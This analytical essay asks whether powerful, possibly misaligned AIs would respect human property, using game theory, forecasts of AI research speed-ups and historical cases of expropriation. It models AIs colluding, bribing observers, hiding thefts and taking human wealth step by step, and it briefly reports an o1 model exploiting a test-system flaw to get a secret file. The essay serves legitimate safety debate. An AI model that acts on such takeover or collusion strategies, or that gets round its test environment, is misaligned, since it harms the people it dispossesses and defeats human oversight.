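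The host might not mind if the AI took what humans own. Bostrom's "good cosmic citizen" is lawful, cooperative and respectful of the host's preferences, and humans are a very small part of the cosmos. He thinks it might even be wrong for humans to insist that their own norms prevail no matter what.

He also describes a case where the host would prefer a misaligned AI. If attempts to align AI usually fail in the same way, the host may consist mostly of AIs with the resulting goal, which would welcome another. If failures produce competing goals that all require vast resources, the host might prefer AIs aligned with humans. Human wishes are easier to satisfy, since most of us would choose one guaranteed galaxy over a 1% chance of a hundred.

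Bostrom notes that some self-interested reasons for good conduct depend on uncertainty. An AI that behaves well because it doesn't know what other agents exist may stop once it learns more.

Turchin tries to use the uncertainty to protect humanity. In a text addressed to future AIs, he urges them to behave as if an invisible peer always had control over them. He builds on Rolf Nelson's public promise in 2007 that if people ever created a friendly AI, it would simulate rogue AIs and turn off any that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI would then have to wonder whether it was one of the simulations. Turchin points out that it might also doubt that anyone would ever build the friendly AI, or that the friendly AI could simulate it.

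Most of Turchin's roughly 40 arguments resemble Pascal's wager, which says that even a small chance that God exists makes it prudent to believe. An AI might ignore such small chances. Turchin replies that the chance of living in a simulation is probably above 50%. That may be so, but the AI's decision depends on the chance that it lives in a simulation whose operator punishes it for taking from humans, which could be far lower.

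The other standard objection is that opposite wagers cancel out, because one can also imagine an operator who wants humans gone. Turchin answers that extinction is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can change its mind later. This is a good reason to put off killing everyone but a much weaker reason to respect property, because an AI that has taken someone's land can give it back. Turchin estimates that publishing his text improves humanity's chances of survival by about 1%.

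### A very small cost

Turchin asks for only a millionth of an AI's resources. If the AI controlled a galaxy, that would be the energy of about 100,000 stars, plenty for us. Some people go further and expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large that they won't need our planet.

Yudkowsky disagrees. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up that share of its energy if it left a gap to keep Earth lit. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to a stranger without a reason. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could do fewer than three billion of the far larger number of things open to him.

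Yudkowsky is right that having little to gain by taking is not itself a reason to hold back. When L is zero, the AI takes what humans own, however small G is. But when G is small, even a weak reason to hold back is enough. If G in the hidden-peer example were 1 instead of 100, the AI would hold back if it saw even a 1 in 19,000 chance of a peer that would punish it. The vastness of space therefore helps Turchin's case only if fear of punishment outweighs hope of reward, because if the two cancel out, the AI takes even the $77.

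G also probably wouldn't be small when it mattered. The figure for sunlight applies only to an AI that can already enclose the Sun. Until it can, Earth's mines, power stations and chips are almost everything within its reach, and people own nearly all of them.

Keeping people alive would also take far fewer resources than letting them keep what they own. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI could easily provide that much power and still take everyone's land.

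An easygoing AI might stop growing before it had any use for Earth. Yudkowsky expects companies to replace an AI like that with a more profitable one, and adds that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it. His evidence is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the server and had it print the secret file. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent at assigned tasks, but weaker evidence that they would want all the sunlight.

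### How likely a lone dominant AI looks now

In January 2026, Assadi thought a dominant AI unlikely, largely because he put the chance of an explosion in AI software at only 5–10%. Evidence from November 2026 makes that figure look low.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Ajeya Cotra (2026) summarises the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI's own contribution is probably most of the reason the pace is still so high. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached this conclusion.

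Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Better software is only one source of better models, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she estimates a speedup of roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff estimate about twelve.

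In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model. They now think that AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

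But AI could take over AI research without causing an explosion. Assadi took his r from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an explosion afterwards. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would stop extra labour from helping at all. Davidson thinks the shortage could still limit the benefit of extra labour later, which was also Assadi's main worry.

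Some improvements also work only in very large training runs, and companies couldn't keep enlarging those runs with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this would slow an explosion only slightly.

OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss also show a sharp change. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to data for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

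gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of human research came to fruition in a single model in about March 2026. If so, the jump says little about AI speeding up its own development.

A dominant AI would also need its rivals to fall behind, and so far they have kept catching up. In late 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, responded to METR's report by comparing companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable models are. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and it took the lead. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and it overtook OpenAI. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at different times. If so,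 competitors can also achieve Anthropic's speed-up, or already have.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both, but it doesn't measure anything that models learn from reinforcement learning, so it is a poor guide to whose model is ahead.

A short lead could still become decisive if progress became much faster. At ten times today's speed, a developer three months ahead of a rival on the same path would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at today's speed. Even then, an AI would need time to turn better software into the factories and power stations that would let it do without everyone else, and others could catch up by theft in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an AI that surpassed human researchers,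 and maybe the trained model itself. A stolen copy would be a peer of the original, unless the two had the same aims and worked together.

Several powerful AIs might also become one. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the AIs could build a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or fuse their minds to avoid the losses from competing. They think it is hard to predict whether one dominant AI will emerge. If one emerged by merger, the AIs would have observed one another until then, but the merged AI would have no peer to observe it.

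## Whether taking from humans would alarm other powerful AIs

With several powerful AIs, reputation protects humans only if an AI that robs them would lose the trust of the other AIs. Guive Assadi expects it would, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it wouldn't. They disagree mostly about how likely each AI would think it is to become powerless itself.

### What an observer learns from a theft

Suppose an AI is watching a rival. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival never takes, a 40% chance that it takes only from the powerless, and a 10% chance that it takes from anyone when it would benefit. The rival then seizes the four owners' data centre, which rules out the first possibility. The other two probabilities added up to 50%, so both double to bring the total to 100%. The observer now thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival takes only from the powerless and a 20% chance that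 it takes from anyone.

An observer that is sure to stay powerful is at risk only from a rival that takes from anyone, so its risk rises from 10% to 20%. An observer with an even chance of becoming powerless must add half the chance that the rival takes only from the powerless, so its risk rises from 30% (10% plus 20%) to 60% (20% plus 40%).

| Chance that the observer becomes powerless | Its risk before the theft | Its risk after | Increase |
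|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 10% | 14% | 28% | 14 points |
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 50 points |

The risk doubles in every row, but the observers may still react differently. Suppose each observer earns 400 from dealing with the rival but exposes holdings worth 1,000 by doing so. Before the theft, an observer that is sure to stay powerful expects to lose 100 and one with an even chance of decline expects to lose 300, so both deal with the rival. After the theft, the expected losses rise to 200 and 600, so only the observer that is sure to stay powerful keeps dealing with the rival.

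The farmer's neighbours in If Anyone Builds It are in the top row, because they will never be hens. Assadi puts most AIs much further down, since better ones will replace them. Filan suggested that progress might end once nobody could get any more out of each atom. Assadi answered that AIs could still become obsolete through changes in fashion, as when the best maker of one children's bracelet loses out to the best maker of the next. He also wondered whether AIs might simply want to retire, but didn't want to rely on that. (An obsolete AI isn't necessarily powerless. It might keep good guards and strong allies.)

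Decline also matters only if the rival would treat a fallen AI as it treats a human. The rival might take from humans but leave even weak AIs alone. If an observer with an even chance of decline thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the rival would treat fallen AIs like humans, its risk goes from 14% to 28%, as in the second row. And if AIs can inspect one another's minds, they may learn nothing new from a theft.

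Guive Assadi alludes to the German pastor Martin Niemöller's poem about failing to speak out while the Nazis came for other people. Niemöller supported Hitler at first, but became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi takes the lesson to be that people protect themselves by not violating the rights of others. But Niemöller learned this only after the danger reached people close to him, which was too late for the earlier victims.

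### From alarm to punishment

An AI alarmed by a rival that takes from humans can protect itself by refusing to deal with that rival, provided the rival can't reach its holdings any other way. An AI that expects to become powerless can't count on this, because once it is powerless it won't be able to keep anyone out. It needs other AIs to make taking from the powerless unprofitable. Economists call this community enforcement, where strangers punish an offender for what it did to someone else.

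Kandori showed that this can work even if each agent knows nothing beyond its own experience. In the strategy Wolitzky (2022) describes in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, everyone cooperates until somebody cheats them, and from then on they cheat everyone they meet. Those partners do the same, and the cheating spreads until it reaches whoever started it. Patient players cooperate to avoid setting this off.

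A few members who always cheat are enough to ruin cooperation in a large community. Suppose each of 1,000 members has a 1% chance of being such a cheat. The most likely number of cheats is ten, but eleven is only about 9% less likely. An ordinary member who starts cheating therefore looks much like an eleventh constant cheat, and has little to fear. Wolitzky and a colleague proved that in large communities of this kind almost nobody cooperates, however patient the members are. Cooperation can return if members know one another by name and tell each partner what they think of everybody else.

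A handful of powerful AIs would probably know each other by name, and the seizure of a data centre would be hard to hide, though smaller thefts might be easier to conceal. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) proves that when members of a community can choose which evidence of their own past conduct to disclose, they almost never cooperate if they live long enough. A long life normally makes a good reputation more valuable, but it also gives an AI time to collect good records to show instead of the bad ones.

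Victims may keep quiet too. When eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other, sellers often answered a bad rating with one of their own. In 2008 eBay changed the system so that only buyers gave ratings, probably for this reason. Humans who still needed something from an AI might likewise hesitate to report that it had taken from them.

Even if everyone knows about the theft, punishing the thief costs money. Suppose the theft makes each of ten AIs 30 percentage points more likely to lose holdings worth 1,000. If all ten boycott the thief, the risk returns to its old level, and each AI loses 40 in trade to avoid an expected loss of 300. But if each boycott lowers everyone's risk by three points, an AI that joins loses 40 in trade and saves itself only 30, so it does better to leave the boycott to the other nine.

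The usual solution is to also punish those who fail to punish offenders. Under the labels in Kandori's model, an AI that kept trading with a thief could lose its own good standing and, as a result, everyone else's business. Medieval merchant guilds organised boycotts of rulers in a similar way.

AIs could also pay a specialist to punish offenders. In a model by Wolitzky and Daron Acemoglu, if everyone stops cooperating for good after an offence, the enforcer has nothing to gain by punishing the offender. It works better if the others resume cooperation once the enforcer has done so. A police AI would therefore need an income that stopped whenever it let a thief go. It would also have to be strong enough to beat the thief, so it might be able to steal from others itself.

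None of this requires the community to protect outsiders. Wolitzky describes an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, in which people decided how much money to give to someone else. People were equally generous to their own ethnic group and to others when recipients couldn't see who was giving, but gave substantially more to their own group when recipients could. The researchers concluded that people expected punishment from their own group but not from others. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like this from AIs, and the experiment suggests that it could happen without any special hostility to humans.

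### Buying off the observers

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits on their power when it is in their interest, but citizens in different positions find it hard to agree on how to police those limits. A ruler can make agreement harder by robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with another.

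In Cason and Mui's *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), people played a game of this kind for money. A leader could take from either of two other players. The victim lost 6, of which the leader kept 2 and gave 1 to the other player, while the remaining 3 were wasted. The theft failed only if both players resisted, and resisting cost them money whether or not it worked.

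When players changed groups every round, leaders took from somebody 92.5% of the time in the later rounds. When the same three people played together repeatedly, leaders did so between 67% and 88% of the time, depending on how long the groups lasted and how they ended. The leader could switch victims at any time, so the spared player had good reason to fear being next, but usually let the theft go ahead.

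Objecting often made a player the next victim. In some of the eight-round games, the leader kept taking almost throughout. Nine of these games began with only the spared player resisting, and in eight of them the leader then turned on that player. When the experimenters shuffled the players' labels so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted, joint resistance nearly tripled, from 8.4% to 24.8%. So fear of being next might lead an AI to keep quiet about a theft from humans.

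Talking in private helped a lot. With simple messages that the leader couldn't see, the rate of taking fell below 45% in the groups that stayed together longest. Whether the spared player promised to resist mattered most. In another experiment, Cason and Mui (2015) let people write whatever they liked, and successful joint resistance rose from 15% to 58%. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that replacing each player with a group made no difference to the rates of taking or resistance.

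AIs could presumably talk to one another at least as well as the players in these experiments did. But the victims supplied half of the resistance, and humans might have little to contribute against much stronger AIs. AIs that wanted to take from humans could also talk in private.

### Taking together

In a simple example, three AIs each earn 20 a period from trading with each of the others. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trade with one partner is worth 180. Humans own things worth 300 to whoever takes them, and the takers share the proceeds equally. Any AI that doesn't take from humans refuses to trade with those that do.

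| AIs that take | Gain for each taker | Trade each taker loses | Trade each outsider gives up by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 360 | 180 |
| Two | 150 | 180 | 360 |
| Three | 100 | 0 | no outsiders |

The boycott deters one AI from taking alone, and it would deter two from taking together if they expected the third to carry it out. But the third may not, because it would have to give up all its trade to boycott them both. If it doesn't boycott them, the two gain 150 each and lose nothing. If all three take, each gains 100 and nobody is left to punish them.

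One AI could also bribe another. Suppose it takes the 300 and pays the second AI 50 to keep trading with it. It then loses only the third AI's trade and ends up 70 ahead. The third AI could threaten to stop trading with the accomplice too, but the accomplice would then be choosing between two equally valuable partners, and the 50 would make the briber the better choice. With ten AIs trading on the same terms, an accomplice would lose eight partners to keep one, and a bribe of that size wouldn't be enough.

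Three AIs that rob humans together might each worry that the other two will rob it next. Suppose each has holdings worth 900, and the theft would raise its risk of losing them by as much as in the inference example. An AI that is sure to stay powerful loses 90 in expectation and gains 100, so it joins in. An AI with an even chance of decline loses 270 in expectation for the same gain, so it should refuse. But refusing helps it only if the refusal stops the theft. If the other two would go ahead regardless, it faces much the same danger either way and is better off taking its share.

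An AI that proposed the theft would reveal to the others that it was willing to steal, so being the first to suggest it would be risky, at least if some of them might object.

### Generations of AIs

Assadi argues that useful AIs will protect useless owners because they expect to become useless themselves. This argument requires each generation to have a successor. Suppose each generation is strong for one period and obsolete in the next. While it is strong, it could take 100 from those who are already obsolete. It will retire with savings of 150, because the economy is growing. Every generation honours the holdings of those who honoured their predecessors' holdings, and takes from those who didn't.

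At a discount factor of 0.9, an AI that takes from humans gains 100 now but loses savings with a present value of 135, so it does better to respect their property. The next generation gains from punishing an offender, because it does so by taking the offender's savings.

If a generation of AIs knows it is the last, it has no successor to fear, so it takes from the generation before it. By backward induction, every earlier generation does the same, including the one that could rob humans now.

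The rule can survive if nobody knows when the end will come. If each generation thinks there is a 20% chance that it is the last, the expected loss from taking is 108, which is more than the gain of 100. At 30%, the expected loss is 94.5, so the AI takes. The threshold is about 26%.

Uncertainty about which generation of AIs will be last protects humans only if the chance of being last stays below the 26% threshold for as far ahead as AIs can see. Suppose AIs can foresee that progress will be close to its limits in ten generations, and that the chance of being last will then be above 26%. The tenth generation will take from humans, even though it might have a successor. The ninth therefore has no reason to hold back, and the same reasoning applies to each generation before it.

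A known end doesn't always have this effect. Cason and Mui cite a 1987 result by Benoit and Krishna about games that have more than one equilibrium even when people play them only once. Players can agree to finish on a good equilibrium if everyone has behaved and on a bad one if somebody hasn't, which gives them a reason to behave earlier. Secure and insecure property might likewise both be equilibria for the last generation of AIs, which could choose between them according to what its predecessors had done. In the experiment, leaders took 67% to 80% of the time when players knew which round was the last and 88% when the roll of a die could end the game at any point. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a known end clearly didn't make leaders take much more often.

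Each generation must also know how the one before it behaved, though it may not need to know much. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), agents deal with one partner when young and another when old, and the later partner gets a one-bit record. For AIs, one bit could be enough to record whether an AI had honoured its predecessors' holdings, if nobody could forge it.

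The bigger difficulty for humans is that the same rule works if it covers only obsolete AIs. The first generation of AIs could then take everything from humans and still keep its own savings, because its successors wouldn't count humans among the predecessors the rule protects. AIs that expect to become obsolete have a reason to want some rule that protects the obsolete, but they could exclude humans from it without putting their own savings at risk.

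### Taking by degrees

Instead of seizing property, AIs that controlled a government could tax land, let inflation reduce people's savings, or change the rules about who may own a power station. A tax of 2% a year, paid out of the property itself, takes half of it in about 35 years. At 5% inflation, cash loses half its value in about 14 years.

Observers would learn little from each step, because an honest AI might also support a tax, for example to pay for roads. The observer described earlier thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival never takes. Suppose an AI of that type would support the tax with probability 0.6, and the other two types with probability 0.9. When the rival supports the tax, the chance that it never takes falls only to 40%. If the observer has an even chance of becoming powerless, its own risk of being taken from rises from 30% to 36%, compared with 60% after an open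 seizure.

After ten such taxes, the chance that the rival never takes would be below 2% if each tax were independent evidence. The taxes might not be independent, since one long war could justify all ten. The owners would have lost about 18% of their property after ten taxes. Observers may well work out what is happening, but no particular tax would be a shared signal to act, and an AI that started a boycott alone would bear all the losses from it.

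A public ruling can help parties coordinate by giving them a common signal. Wolitzky describes a model by Hadfield and Weingast in which a seller sometimes cheats one of two buyers, and only a boycott by both would hurt the seller enough to stop the cheating. The buyers can't talk to each other, and each sees only how the seller treated it. They can still boycott together if both report to an institution that announces whether the seller cheated, and its announcements are accurate enough.

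More detailed law may have a similar effect. Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr (2024), in *Missing Discussions*, argue that Islamic law covered far more than Western law did, which made it easier for citizens to identify abuses of power and act together against them. If there were a published limit on how much AIs could tax human property, any tax above it would be a clear breach. But AIs could still tax up to the limit without alarming anyone.

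Assadi's argument is mainly about total expropriation. When Filan pressed him on partial losses, they discussed Thomas Jefferson's policy towards American Indians. As Assadi described it, the United States would press them to take up modern farming, give them ploughs and training in exchange for most of their land, and recognise their borders around the rest. He thought they might need only 10% of their land. He called the policy a "semi-coerced sale" and considered it economically rational, though he didn't claim it was just.

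AIs could do the same to humans. They could buy nine-tenths of what people own at prices people were in no position to refuse, and other AIs would see a series of sales. Humans could then lose most of what they own without causing the general collapse of confidence that is supposed to protect them.

Humans would be better protected if measures that gradually take their wealth also affected AIs. An AI with large cash savings has its own reason to oppose inflation, whatever it thinks of humans, but it has no such reason to oppose a tax that applies only to biological owners.

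### When several powerful AIs would protect humans

Humans would be safest among many AIs of different abilities that keep their savings after newer AIs replace them and can't foresee an end to the replacements. Those AIs would also have to see humans as the first group to become obsolete, and be ready to shun anyone who traded with a thief. It would help if humans and AIs owned the same kinds of property under the same published rules, because AIs then couldn't easily weaken human ownership without weakening their own.

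Two or three AIs that could upgrade themselves indefinitely would give human property much less protection. They would have little fear of decline, and they could divide the property in a single agreement, since nobody else would have the power to object. They might still watch each other closely and keep every promise to one another.

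## How strong states and rulers have treated weaker owners while others watched

Rulers have often been strong enough to take what merchants, lenders or neighbouring peoples owned, and others could usually see when they did. Their record is the closest thing we have to a test of whether a bad reputation does enough harm to a strong actor to stop it from taking what weaker parties own.

### Merchants who could stay away

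A medieval merchant who took goods to a foreign town depended on its ruler for protection. In about 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan, and English merchants beat and robbed all the Flemings there in response. The victims' home cities could seldom attack a distant port, because fortifications gave defenders the advantage. But merchants could stop coming, and the ruler would lose their tolls.

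In 1994 Greif, Milgrom and Weingast published a model of when this threat works, and *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* gives a later version. In the model, a town charges merchants a toll and pays for their protection. It can save money by leaving some of them unprotected, or make money by seizing their goods. Trade grows as more merchants come, but once the town has as many as it can use, losing one makes almost no difference.

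Suppose 1,000 merchants bring trade worth 1,000,000 a year, which is the most the town can support. The town takes 10% in tolls and spends 5% on protection, so it keeps 50,000. It saves 50 by leaving one merchant unprotected. Suppose also that if a fraction s of the merchants stays away, trade falls by the fraction s², so losing one merchant in a thousand reduces trade by only a millionth. With a discount factor of 0.95, the town's losses are:

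| Who stays away for good | Trade lost per year | Town's loss per year | Value of that loss today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheated merchant | 1 | 0.05 | about 1 |
| He and four friends | 25 | 1.25 | about 24 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 |

The town gains by cheating one merchant unless many others react. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast considered a town that loses only the merchants it cheats and a proportionate number of their friends. They proved that if each merchant is small enough, the town can't be trusted at the most profitable volume of trade, however patient it is. In the respect condition, L is then close to zero, even though the town can't do without the merchants as a group.

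A guild can solve this by telling everybody. Even if it noticed only one such case in a thousand, the town's expected loss would be 950, far more than the 50 it saved.

A boycott is hard to maintain, though. Once most merchants have left, the few who remain become valuable, so the town has good reason to treat them well and the others are tempted to return. Many guilds controlled trade in their home towns and could exclude a member who broke a boycott. Flemish merchants adopted a rule for such exclusions in 1240. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) argue in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that guilds didn't need to enforce boycotts among their members, as long as they could limit who joined.

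Boycotts sometimes worked. In about 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders from North Africa a 10% tariff, though Islamic law specified 5%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the extra charge. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later he promised compensation and the merchants returned, but they were robbed again and many died. When a later ruler invited the Italians back, they refused to come on a promise alone.

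The history of Bruges is the most useful for thinking about AIs. In 1280 most of its foreign merchants, including Italians, Spaniards and Germans, moved their trade to another town because of constant abuses. They came back two years later with a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but kept ignoring the Germans' rights. The German organisation in Bruges included only merchants who were in the city at the time, and it couldn't punish merchants back in Germany who broke a boycott.

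The German towns learned to enforce a boycott together in a dispute with Norway. In 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship, the towns stopped selling food to Norway and stationed ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. Bremen had refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of all the German trading posts abroad. By 1307 the Germans were able to boycott Bruges on their own, and this time Bruges kept the agreement that followed. During another boycott in 1358, Bruges offered special privileges to merchants from Cologne, but Cologne turned them down.

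So for a quarter of a century Bruges honoured its agreements only with those who could hurt it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to behave much the same way. The Italians and Spaniards could easily have concluded that they might be next, but the Germans became safe only when they could punish Bruges themselves. Sometimes other merchants were the attackers. Pisans attacked the Genoese quarter of Constantinople in 1162, and Venetians destroyed it in 1171.

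The evidence for the model is good but not independent, because its creators designed the model to explain this history. It's also hard to isolate the effect of security on trade. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before a 1161 agreement protected its merchants, and it then rose to 1,057. The agreement also reduced customs duties, though probably by too little to explain the increase.

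### Governments that wanted to borrow again

A lender to a foreign government is in a weaker position than a merchant, because the government already has the money when repayment is due. The usual explanation is that governments repay because they want to borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argued in *Sovereign Debt* that this reason isn't enough to support lending to small countries.

Their proof, in a 1988 version of the paper, depends on what a government can do with money it doesn't repay. No country can owe more than its entire future income is worth, so its debt must have a limit. Suppose a country has reached a limit of 100, the interest rate is 5%, and the country is due to repay 20. If it does, it owes 80, which grows to 84 by next year. If the harvest then fails, it can borrow 16 before reaching the limit again.

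But it could instead default and put the 20 in a foreign bank, where it grows to 21. When the harvest fails, the country withdraws 16 and still has 5 left. It is just as well protected against bad harvests as it would have been with good credit, and it has 5 more. Lenders can foresee this, so they don't lend in the first place. (The full proof also covers uncertain harvests, with the country buying insurance abroad instead of just saving.)

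Bulow and Rogoff conclude that lenders can't rely only on a country's concern for its reputation as a borrower. They need another penalty for default, such as seizing the country's foreign assets or obstructing its trade, and will lend no more than that penalty would cost the country. A default might also damage the country's reputation in other matters and lead to a trade war, for example, but the country could still borrow no more than the trade war would cost it.

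By contrast, Tomz (2007), in *Reputation and International Cooperation*, found that reputations consistently guided lending and repayment over three centuries. He used data on all sovereign borrowers and material from archives in nine countries. Investors treated first-time borrowers differently from established ones, and changed their view of a government when it acted contrary to their expectations. He found surprisingly little evidence that creditors had forced governments to pay by threatening military action or trade sanctions, or by colluding to deny defaulters new loans.

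These two findings are less contradictory than they look. In Bulow and Rogoff's model, the country saves the money it didn't repay. Governments often prefer to spend it, and one that does will still need lenders when the harvest fails. Tomz's evidence also suggests that investors didn't need to organise a punishment, because each had its own reason to avoid a government that might default again. This helps Assadi's argument, because nobody has to make sacrifices for a boycott. But the investors who watched a default faced the same risk as those who had just lost money, while AIs watching a theft from humans might not face the same risk as the humans.

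Bulow and Rogoff's argument also suggests a danger that the respect condition can hide, which is that what an AI takes may replace what the observers would withhold. In the data-centre example, if the observers are certain to react, the AI loses 10 a period, or 190 in total, so it doesn't take chips worth 100. But if their main threat is to stop renting it chips, and the seized chips would replace half of them, the AI loses only 5 a period, or 95 in total, so it takes the data centre.

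### Governments with other possible rebels

Observers can also make a strong actor harsher, as in the chain-store game. A government that lets one region secede may encourage others to demand the same, so it has a reason to fight the first. The observers here are the country's other ethnic groups, who can withhold their obedience.

Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, tested this on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement if the country had many ethnic groups and if the land that might later be disputed was valuable. Governments that refused one movement were less likely to face a second or third. In *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede*, Walter argues that ethnic groups decide whether to challenge a government partly based on its earlier concessions. In her book *Reputation and Civil War*, she interprets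 Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh as warnings to the country's other minorities.

Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, cast serious doubt on Walter's main finding. They counted 450 movements in the period Walter studied, but gaps in the data left her with 86, in 51 countries. More than half of the movements in the list she used were violent, compared with about 30% in the new one. She also missed many concessions. India gave the Nagas and the Tripuris their own states in 1963 and 1972, but Walter recorded no accommodation of either group. She found no accommodation in 59% of the 51 movements for which both datasets include the government's response. Sambanis and colleagues put that share at only 4%, or 16% on a stricter definition of accommodation.

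With these corrections, the number of ethnic groups no longer had a significant effect. Walter's original result also depended heavily on India, which made up almost a tenth of her cases. In a new random sample, governments with more ethnic groups were, if anything, slightly more willing to make concessions.

Other evidence still supports part of the theory. Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, studied ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013. Granting a group autonomy made other groups more likely to rebel, but only if the first group had fought for it. The new rebels were groups that had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. India's experience fits this pattern. In the 1950s its government made concessions only to moderates, and demands for autonomy spread without organised armed conflict. After it started negotiating with extremists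 in the late 1960s, violent movements spread in the north-east. In 1989 a leader of the Bodo rebels there said that the government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

Observers in these studies seem to have drawn narrow conclusions. They learned whether fighting worked, which mattered mainly to groups with a grievance of their own. Sambanis and colleagues suggest that governments' reputations may be equally narrow. For example, independence for Puerto Rico, a territory with an unusual legal status, might set no precedent for Alaska, which is a state. Assadi thinks that if the other states expropriated Alaska, every American owner would fear being next. Filan pointed out that other Americans can easily see themselves in an Alaskan's position. If Sambanis and colleagues are right about Puerto Rico, a difference in legal status could be enough to weaken that fear, and the difference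 between humans and AIs could be much greater.

### People who could not take their land elsewhere

Guive Assadi argues that even conquerors rarely take everything. The British left some Indian royal houses their lands, which those families kept until 1948. On AXRP, Assadi described a Mongol plan to kill the conquered Chinese and turn their country into pasture. An adviser named Yelü Chucai thought this was stupid and suggested taxing the Chinese instead. Assadi also said that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern.

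These conquerors spared people who were useful to them. The Mongols could collect taxes from Chinese farmers only if they let them live, whether or not anyone else was watching. The stories are therefore better evidence for Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade than for Assadi's argument that the strong would protect people with nothing to offer.

The expulsion of the Cherokee from Georgia is a more direct test of reputation. Under Thomas Jefferson's policy, the Cherokee had adopted modern farming and a government like that of the United States. White settlers kept invading their land anyway. Andrew Jackson's administration then broke the government's agreements with them and sent them to Oklahoma.

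Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Tribes further west were watching, and they could refuse to sell land or make peace. In his account, they learned not to trust the United States, which made negotiations much harder and later wars costlier.

It's quite plausible that the western tribes drew this conclusion, but Assadi doesn't name a negotiation that failed because of it. The later wars may also have had other causes. Settlers wanted the western tribes' land whatever had happened in Georgia, and those tribes might have fought for it even if the United States had kept every earlier treaty. To separate these causes, we would need to compare tribes that knew what had happened to the Cherokee with similar tribes that didn't.

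If Assadi is right about the cost, it still didn't save the Cherokee. He blames Jackson's racism and the government's inability to keep settlers out. The second problem could arise without racism. A settler who seized a farm kept all of it, while the cost of the tribes' distrust fell on the whole country. Suppose the farm was worth $500 to him and the seizure later cost the United States $5,000 in extra fighting. Split among 13 million people, that cost would be a small fraction of a cent each. AIs could have the same problem if others judged them as a group. Each copy of a model might gain by taking something, while all the copies shared the damage to the model's reputation.

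White landowners were watching too, and they mattered much more to the government than the western tribes did. They should have been alarmed if taking the Cherokee's land had made all property seem unsafe. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but that same year Georgia began giving Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery. The people who entered evidently expected the state to respect their titles, even though it had ignored those of the Cherokee.

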